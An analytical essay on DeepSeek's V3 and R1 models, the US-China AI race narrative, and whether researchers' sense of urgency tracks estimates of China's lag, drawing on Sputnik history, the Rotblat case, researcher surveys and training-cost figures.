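# DeepSeek, changing estimates of China's position in AI, and whether researchers' sense of urgency follows them

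## Fear of a rival as a motive, and how DeepSeek can test it

DeepSeek is a private Chinese company, based in Hangzhou, that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released a model named R1 that performed about as well as ChatGPT, and many Americans spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Analysts have since raised and lowered their estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI several times. Those revisions make it possible to examine the old belief that scientists work harder, or go to work for their government, when they fear that an enemy will get a decisive technology first. If fear drives them, their sense of urgency should weaken when the enemy turns out to be further behind than they thought.

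### DeepSeek and the vocabulary of the contest

Jimmy Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, describes DeepSeek as a firm that began in quantitative trading before turning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. He considered it an outlier in China, with no strong connection to the government. It has since taken money from some of the country's largest companies. In November 2026, the financial news site cnyes listed the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL among 31 partners in DeepSeek's second funding round. The release list on DeepSeek's website (DeepSeek, 2025) includes V3 in December 2024, R1 a few weeks later, a preview of V4 in April 2026, and two versions of V4.1-Flash, in September and October 2026.

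DeepSeek's best-known models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access. Outsiders can still learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's outputs. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collects comments from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. One of them, Michael Horowitz, thought DeepSeek's ability to build on other firms' models and outputs was a sign that being first may bring only a limited advantage.

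The American government tries to preserve the advantage with export controls that limit China's access to advanced AI chips. The controls began in October 2022 and take time to work. Goodrich points out that DeepSeek bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, and that for a year after the controls began it could still legally buy the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the rules. He expected the controls to hinder the company later, when it needed many more chips.

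Every estimate also refers to the frontier, the set of the most capable AI models publicly available at a given date, and the lag, the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the American frontier. If the lag is seven months, the best Chinese model today does about as well as the best American model did seven months ago. Measuring the lag requires a common scale. The research group Epoch AI builds one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from many separate benchmarks, and one of its comparisons found an average lag of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests both Chinese and American models.

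### What Sputnik did

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957. Less than two weeks later, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that many Americans accepted Soviet claims of technological superiority. According to *One Small Ball in the Air*, a history of the first month, the furor took several days to build, while opinion-makers worked out what the satellite meant for national security. Policy changed within a year. President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and graduate fellowships, on 2 September 1958, and NASA began operating on 1 October. According to Natural History's *Fellow Traveler*, funding for the National Science Foundation tripled right after Sputnik and by 1968 was a dozen times its earlier level.

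It is less clear how much of this the satellite caused. School reform had already been under discussion for most of a decade, according to Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007). American Heritage describes senators, including Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy, using the launch to undercut Eisenhower, and WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* cites historians who regard the education crisis as mostly rhetoric. People who already had plans used the launch to advance them. Laws and budgets are also poor evidence of what motivated scientists. A student who took a defence fellowship in 1959 may have done so out of fear of the Soviet Union or for the three years of funding.

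### Threat-based motivation and its neighbours

Threat-based motivation means working harder, or entering government service, for fear that an adversary will get a decisive technology first. It is hard for an observer to distinguish from other motives. A researcher who works through the weekend may want the pay, the prestige of a famous result or the answer to a problem, or may have heard that another American company is about to release a better model. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. It treats the race narrative, in which the United States and China compete for AI dominance and the loser suffers lasting harm, as largely a Western fiction.

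Different things would weaken each of these motives. A lower salary weakens the motive of pay, and a dull problem weakens curiosity. News that China has fallen six months further behind should affect neither. Fear of China is the only motive that such news should directly weaken.

Some older survey evidence suggests that fear of a rival motivates some AI professionals. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a spring 2020 survey of AI professionals at American companies about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. Respondents most often chose interesting problems as a benefit of this work. Asked what would make them more willing to do it, 40 percent of those already positive about such work picked an increased threat from foreign adversaries, against 9 percent of those who were negative.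 These groups had only 53 and 33 people, so the 9 percent is three respondents, and only 4 percent of the people invited replied. The result is only a hint, but if threats mainly motivate people who already like defence work, a test that averages over all researchers could miss a real response.

### Why a government would want to know

Governments are poorly placed to recruit AI researchers, whether as employees, reservists or contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most of the expertise the United States would need in an AI-related security crisis lies outside government, and that government teams, including CAISI's, are small and overextended. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take more than a year, and foreign citizens, who are a significant share of the AI experts in America,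 cannot get one. Conflict-of-interest rules are a further obstacle for anyone who holds company stock.

Federal pay limits are also far below what OpenAI pays. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), a post by the federal personnel office, gives the normal ceiling for critical positions as $253,100 in 2026. The president has approved up to $400,000 for as many as 400 positions, but these are for investment programmes in fields such as critical minerals, not for an AI laboratory. At OpenAI, stock-based pay alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), about six times the normal federal ceiling. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a rough figure of more than $30 million a year for the most sought-after people.

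A government that cannot match such offers needs another way to appeal to researchers, and fear of China is an obvious choice. Their motivation would matter even more if the U.S. government took over AGI development. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines what such a project would need and says it might absorb many or even most of the companies' employees.

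### Three patterns

Let *g* be the estimated lag in months, as researchers know it at a given date, and let *U* be how urgent they consider the contest with China, judged by what they say, how they answer surveys and which jobs they take. *U* can respond to *g* in three ways.

- **Tracking:** urgency moves both ways. It rises when *g* shrinks and falls when *g* grows.
- **Ratchet:** urgency rises when *g* shrinks but does not fall when *g* grows again.
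- **Fixed:** urgency does not respond to *g*.

An example with invented numbers shows how to tell the three patterns apart. Suppose *U* runs from 0 to 100. Under tracking, let *U* = 80 − 3*g*. Under a ratchet, use the same formula but replace *g* with the smallest lag anyone has estimated so far. Under the fixed pattern, *U* stays at 40.

| Date (invented) | Estimated lag *g*, months | *U* if tracking | *U* if ratchet | *U* if fixed |
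|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 65 | 65 | 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 44 | 65 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 71 | 71 | 40 |

Between dates 1 and 2, a shock cuts the estimated lag from 20 months to 5, and urgency jumps under both tracking and the ratchet, so the shock alone can't distinguish them. At date 3, when the estimated lag grows back to 12 months, urgency falls to 44 under tracking but stays at 65 under the ratchet. By date 4 the two agree again. Measuring urgency only after alarming news would therefore miss the only observation that distinguishes them, so the quiet months, when China seemed to slip back, deserve as much attention as the shocks.

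Urgency may also rise for reasons unrelated to China, for instance because AI itself grows more powerful. Adding five points per date turns the fixed column into 40, 45, 50, 55. This series rises and never falls, so it could be mistaken for a ratchet, but the size of the steps distinguishes the two. A true ratchet with the same upward drift would rise by 50 points at date 2 and by 5 at date 3, whereas the drifting fixed series rises by 5 each time.

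The patterns have different consequences for recruiters. If urgency tracks the estimates, an alarming one makes researchers more willing to join only until the next reassuring one, so it would make sense to sign people up in advance, as the Institute for Law & AI proposes with its national reserve corps. If urgency works like a ratchet, rising with alarming estimates but not falling with reassuring ones, one scare is enough. Officials then lose nothing when the scare turns out to be exaggerated, which gives them an uncomfortable incentive to exaggerate. If urgency is fixed, news about China brings in nobody new, although researchers may have sound reasons for holding their urgency steady.

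### The physicist who left

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew out of this kind of fear. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* reports that from 1939 to 1942 Americans mainly described it as an effort to catch up with Germany. The physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos early in 1944, wanting a bomb that would deter Hitler from using one. In a statement quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled seeing at once from the scale of the American effort that his fear was groundless. *Joseph Rotblat* also records that he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late that year an American intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and gathered evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that this news made him decide to leave, and he sailed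 for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once the German failure was clear. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat said he thought the majority of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Those with a social conscience most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying, followed by the hope of ending the war with Japan quickly and, for some, the fear of harming their careers.

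Rotblat's motive followed the evidence, with a delay, but a project started out of fear kept nearly all its staff after the reason for the fear had gone. This doesn't prove a ratchet, because by Rotblat's account his colleagues had not gone on fearing Germany; other motives kept them there, or had done so from the start. Some may not have known what the mission found, since security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told colleagues why he was leaving. His testimony also needs some care, because he wrote it down four decades later, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of it. The case also differs from DeepSeek's in scale, since Germany had dropped out entirely, while the estimates of China's lag move by months.

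### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from asking the same researchers the same questions before and after each revision, because opinion varies so much from place to place. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), European participants expressed scepticism about runaway AI progress, and one doctoral student contrasted this with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". If urgency about China varies in a similar way, a second survey that included more Californians than the first would show a change even if nobody had changed their mind. Those interviews also cover only a single moment, and data from a single moment can't distinguish between the three patterns.

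Repeated surveys of experts are feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's eighth wave revisited a question from the first, in the summer of 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. But the first wave came half a year after R1, too late for a baseline, and a forecast of AI's effects does not measure urgency about China.

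Dated job moves are the other good source, because they involve giving something up. *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the 2020 survey, treats stated willingness to work on defence projects as a measure of behaviour. That seems generous, since survey respondents give up nothing by saying they are willing. Someone who leaves a company for a federal salary gives up a great deal, so pay can't explain the move, though curiosity or prestige still could. But hiring and clearance take so long that a researcher who applied in the week after R1 might not have started until the autumn or later, by which time the estimates had changed. The date of the decision therefore matters more than the start date, and it is much harder to find.

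Public statements by company heads are plentiful and precisely dated, but they are weaker evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both tie a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. It also notes that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material on the grounds that they would hurt America in the race with China. Altman and Amodei may well believe what they say, but their companies would gain from the belief even if China were two years behind, so their statements need not change when estimates of China's position do. Goodrich faced the same problem after R1's release, when OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic all insisted that computing power still mattered. He granted that the statements might be self-interested and looked instead at American technology companies' spending on data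 centres, which had not changed.

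## Before 2025: the race narrative and what researchers thought

The race narrative was more than seven years old when DeepSeek released R1. In 2017 China's State Council published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the narrative from there. Its author thinks companies oversold the race, and discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped American policy on China.

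### Companies, a commission and the chip controls

Technology companies used the race narrative early on to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors used the narrative to argue for a bigger Pentagon budget. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both firms won large military contracts in those years, including one worth $249 million for Scale in 2022. In January 2025, Wang took out a newspaper advertisement about the "AI War".

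Sam Altman of OpenAI seems to have made a similar pitch in private. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Altman had repeatedly told American intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which retells the report, Altman replied "I've heard things" when asked for his source, and an official who looked into the claim concluded that it was only a sales pitch. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Only one official is reported to have judged Altman's motive, and Altman may have believed a rumour. But if the report is right, the head of a leading laboratory was raising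 the alarm five years before ChatGPT without evidence he could produce.

The race narrative gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". The commission proposed five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders, and AI companies stood to gain from the first two proposals. Commercial interest explains the third less well, because it would reduce American equipment makers' sales.

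Some of the people behind the commission's work later wrote policy. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the October 2022 chip controls to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* records that he also founded CSET and later became head of RAND, a large research organisation. Both CSET and RAND surveyed technical staff about military work, so some of the evidence on researchers' attitudes comes from institutions with ties to the officials behind the controls.

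These officials had an argument that did not depend on anyone's profits. A month before the controls, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) warned that if the United States lost the technology contest, China might cut off rare earths and the most advanced chips, 92 percent of which came from Taiwan, crippling the American military and causing an economic depression. After ChatGPT appeared that November, three further ideas took hold in Washington: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas imply that a lead of a few months could justify almost any sacrifice. But most of the case for haste depends on the last idea, and fails if a country that arrives second can still catch up.

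### The essays of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the widely read essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that AI would be a decisive strategic technology, that the Chinese Communist Party would sooner or later recognise the importance of AGI, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar programme to build computing capacity and power plants. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in persuading others, though someone who sincerely expected such a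 building programme might also invest this way.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of Anthropic described an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a RAND draft. A group of allied countries would build up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in exchange for moving towards liberal democracy. States that refused would face a superior, AI-enhanced military. Chip controls slow down Chinese laboratories that compete with Anthropic, so here too a sincere argument coincides with a commercial interest.

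Others used the same fear to argue for nearly the opposite policy. In 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that anything with the word China attached to it gets done. Company leaders were already talking about a race, without DeepSeek to prompt them, by 3 December 2024, when *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) described Altman's hopes for AI under the incoming president.

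### How far behind China seemed

The people who spread the narrative rarely put a number on China's position, and the figures that existed did not give its lag in months. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a report on American public opinion in 2018, collects several. Jeffrey Ding, in a 2018 report, put China's AI capability at about half of America's. At a major AI conference in 2017, 34 percent of presenters had an American affiliation and 23 percent a Chinese one. The United States had 42 percent of the world's AI companies and China had 23 percent. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Matheny noted that a Stanford index of national strength in AI had consistently ranked the United States first.

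"Half the capability" can't be converted into a lag in time. A country with half as many papers or chips might trail by three months or five years, depending on how fast the leader is moving and how easily others can copy it. The estimate of China's lag before R1 is therefore vague, and so is the size of the shock from R1. Still, each of these measures put America ahead, and the essayists agreed. Aschenbrenner's warning that Beijing would wake up to AGI implies that it had not yet grasped AGI's importance.

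So the alarm grew between 2017 and 2024, though nothing in these figures showed that America had lost first place. That seems to count against the idea that urgency tracks the estimated lag, at least among the people who spread the narrative. They could reply that a leader should worry about how fast the gap is closing, and China's plan aimed to close it by 2030.

The public was less sure that America led at all. In the 2018 survey, each respondent rated the AI research of either the United States or China. Of those asked about the United States, 10 percent called its research the best in the world and another 36 percent rated it above average. The corresponding figures for China were 7 percent and 45 percent.

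### What researchers said when asked

Four surveys give some idea of what technical people thought in these years. The earliest, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), covered researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Aiken and colleagues ran the CSET survey on Pentagon-funded work, and RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* covered software engineers. For the most recent, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London wrote to nearly 100,000 authors of recent AI papers.

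| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Response rate | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September to October 2019 | 524 | 17% | Conference authors worldwide, 80% in academia |
| Aiken and colleagues | March to May 2020 | 160 | 4% | People with AI skills at AI companies in six American cities |
| RAND | December 2020 to April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | Engineers at Silicon Valley firms and defence contractors, and computer science graduates |
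| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | Authors of AI papers in 92 countries, 77% at universities or research organisations |

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust). The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Chinese technology companies scored below every American one except Facebook. But researchers working in the United States gave the American military only 0.73, less than half the 1.56 it got from the American public. (Each person rated only five organisations, so the 0.73 is based on 56 answers.) For a foreign threat to motivate researchers, they need some trust in their own side as well as fear of the other, and these researchers had little trust in the military that would be asking for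 their help.

The same researchers rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems with AI over the next ten years. Most of the problems scored around 2.5 out of 3. "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" came last, at 1.77, whereas the public gave it 2.52. Researchers with a first degree from China rated it at 2.26, those with an American degree at 1.90 and those with a European one at 1.59, though the gap between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some people may have considered the risks real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them. The question is also an imperfect measure of urgency, because a researcher desperate to beat China might give a low score to reducing the risks of competition, while one who wanted the race called off might give a high score.

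The researchers' views on military work depended heavily on the task. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Google had recently dropped Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing images, after thousands of employees protested. Fifty-nine percent of the researchers supported that decision and 9 percent opposed it.

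CSET's respondents, who worked in industry, were friendlier to the Pentagon. Thirty-eight percent felt positive about working on projects it funded, and nearly 40 percent were neutral. Aiken and colleagues asked about their reasons in several ways, and rivalry with China hardly came up. When respondents gave their most convincing reason in their own words, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40 percent mentioned research and funding. One wrote of securing the United States against "non-state and state threats", which could include China. The survey's list of possible benefits included civic duty and advancing the department's mission, but didn't mention foreign rivals. Among the questions about reasons, only the one on what would make people more willing mentioned foreign adversaries, as one of nine factors, and it didn't name a country. The Chinese government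 appeared in a separate question about trust, where it ranked last.

The survey didn't offer "to keep ahead of China" as an option, so the number who would have ticked it is unknown. Someone who ticked civic duty may have been thinking of China, terrorism, or a debt to the country that educated them.

In a later comparison with the RAND survey, CSET described its own survey as conducted in 2019, with 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4 percent. CSET's original report is the better source. It lists about 4,000 invitations and 160 responses, a rate of 4 percent, whereas 164 responses at 1.4 percent would imply nearly 12,000 invitations.

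RAND came closest to asking directly about threat. More than 75 percent of each of its three survey groups saw Russia and China as serious threats to the United States, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, and nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought force was justified to defend America and its NATO allies against aggression. Yet at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Some respondents evidently thought China was dangerous but did not want to build weapons against it. The survey covered China as a military power, and its respondents were software engineers in general, few of whom would have had a view on Chinese language models in early 2021.

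O'Donovan and colleagues gathered their answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, just after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Geopolitics, meaning international competition or conflict driven by AI, accounted for 0.2 percent, or about seven people. The example they quote expresses fear of a new cold war rather than fear of losing one.

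Only a quarter of the respondents who said where they worked were in the United States, and a researcher in India or France has no particular reason to fear an American defeat. But even if all seven had been in the United States, they would have made up only about 1% of the American respondents. Still, the question would miss researchers whose second-greatest worry was China. Respondents also favored public funding for AI in health care and education much more than for military AI.

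### What a 4 percent response can support

Most people who received these surveys did not answer, so the results leave wide uncertainty about what all the recipients thought. If *r* is the share who answered, *p* the share of respondents who hold some view, and *q* the share of nonrespondents who hold it, then the true share is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. In CSET's survey, *r* is 0.04 and *p*, the share of respondents who felt positive, is 0.38. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 1.5 percent, if no nonrespondents felt positive, to 97.5 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about the nonrespondents, and a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

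There are some clues about the people who did not respond to these surveys. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that left out the words "defense" and "security", and the response rate barely changed, which suggests that the subject did not put people off. Self-selection may have been stronger in RAND's survey because the Pentagon paid for the study, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* records. Zhang and colleagues looked up a sample of the people who had not answered them. Sixty-eight percent worked in academia, compared with 80 percent of those who answered, and they had a higher average h-index, a measure of how much a scientist publishes and is cited. The nonrespondents were therefore more senior and more often outside universities, which makes them more like the staff a government would want for an AGI project.

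These problems affect comparisons between the same respondents' answers less than they affect absolute levels. The people who put US-China competition last rated the other problems on the same scale, and the gap was wide. Non-respondents could overturn the ranking only if they differed greatly from respondents about China in particular. But the 1.77 from 2019 and the 0.2 percent from 2024 come from different questions put to different people, so they can't show whether concern rose or fell in between.

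The larger gap is that few company researchers were asked to weigh China or geopolitics against other concerns. The two surveys that invited this comparison reached mostly academics, while CSET and RAND reached company staff but asked mainly about the Pentagon. Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic heard the race narrative from their own chief executives and may have taken it more seriously than a professor would. O'Donovan and colleagues found some differences between sectors, such as more worry about hype among company researchers, but the seven answers they received about geopolitics are too few to compare by sector. The evidence suggests that rivalry with China was a minor worry for most publishing researchers before R1, but it provides no usable baseline for staff at the frontier laboratories.

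### A framing experiment on the public

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey of American adults that included an experiment on whether talk of a race changes people's views. All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official on the need to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and added an appeal to common humanity from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies: investing more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, and working hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of America's advantage.

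Participants weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article had little effect, which is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to motivate people with a Chinese threat. But the comparison group had also just read about an arms race, so the article may have had little to add.

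The result is weak evidence about researchers. They trusted the American military far less than the public did and cared far less about competition with China, so the same article could have persuaded them less, or put them off. Agreeing that the government should spend more is also very different from taking a government job. And the experimenters varied only how the race was framed. They didn't tell participants how far behind China was, and DeepSeek's models would soon change beliefs about that gap.

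## December 2024 and January 2025: DeepSeek's models and the reaction

Most of DeepSeek's engineering went into V3, released in December 2024, but the public took notice only when R1 came out a few weeks later. R1 is V3 with further training, so the two have the same size and design.

### What V3 and R1 were

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its design is a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks the few that suit each token. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reports that the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and that one additional expert handles every token. Because the amount of computation depends mainly on the active parameters, V3 is far cheaper to train and run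 than its full size suggests.

Google had already used the idea for machine translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral had used it in a language model in January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture built on earlier work. DeepSeek's other big saving came from a method, which it had published in May 2024, for compressing the memory that a model keeps of a conversation. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put the reduction at about 93 percent.

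R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced such a model, o1, in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek trained its own by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program marks them by checking the final number in a maths problem or running code against tests. Each answer then gets a score relative to the group, *A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *r* is the answer's own mark, *m* is the average of the 16 marks and *s* is their standard deviation. If four answers are right and marked 1, and twelve are wrong and marked 0, the average is 0.25, each right answer scores about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

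DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, without examples of how to reason. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples at the start of training, followed by further rounds on both reasoning and ordinary tasks.

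| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Maths problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Software engineering | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Factual knowledge | 30.1% | 47.0% |

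DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to access from mainland China. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks with scores for both R1 and o1, and found o1 ahead on six. Two of the 11 are the same Codeforces contests scored in two ways, so if they are counted as one, each model leads on five. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since laboratories tend to publish results that favour their own models. R1 did best on maths and programming puzzles, where a program can check the answer, and was well behind on factual knowledge.

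### The $5.6 million sum

The most quoted number that January was the cost of training V3, usually rounded to $6 million. It comes from a short calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 180,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips.

| Stage | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Main training (14.8 × 180,000) | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
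| Final training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 of these chips, so the main training took about 54 days. The $2 rental price is an assumption, and at $3 the total would be $8.4 million.

Some people thought the figure was a lie. On 24 January the entrepreneur Neal Khosla posted that DeepSeek was a Chinese state "psyop" and was faking its low costs to make American AI unprofitable. Epoch AI checked the figure against the model's design. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes roughly 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's chips could do that in the stated time by running at about 23 percent of their maximum speed. The figure is therefore plausible, and Epoch AI was instead puzzled that the training had cost so much.

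People made misleading comparisons with this sum, which covered only part of DeepSeek's spending. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it left out earlier research and all the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Patel and colleagues, who analyse the chip industry, believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H800. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. If all 50,000 chips were as fast as an H800, they could have done all of V3's training in 56 hours. The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either, because the same chips also served DeepSeek's users and High-Flyer's traders. The number of chips is also an outside estimate.

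The sum also excludes the step from V3 to R1, which Epoch AI estimated at about $1 million. Patel and colleagues noted that the R1 paper gave no figure for computing power and took this as a sign that DeepSeek had more chips than it disclosed. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. This figure leaves out experiments and salaries too, but it suggests that the training run was not enormous.

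### From the release to the market fall

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day Donald Trump took office. People who train language models noticed at once. On 21 January, *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, described R1 as a true replication of o1. By 24 January, R1 was tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

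On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." The next morning, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of Apple's App Store and that investors expected a bad day. Andreessen's firm had funded the website that warned SB 1047 would help China.

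On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost $589 billion in market value, which The Edge Singapore describes as the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion. Nolan (2025) put the loss across American stocks at $1 trillion. Prices had partly recovered by the end of the week.

That Monday, Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries". According to The Hill's *Trump*, he also thought it could be "very much a positive development", because American companies might no longer have to spend so many billions. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, took a harder line at the same event, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

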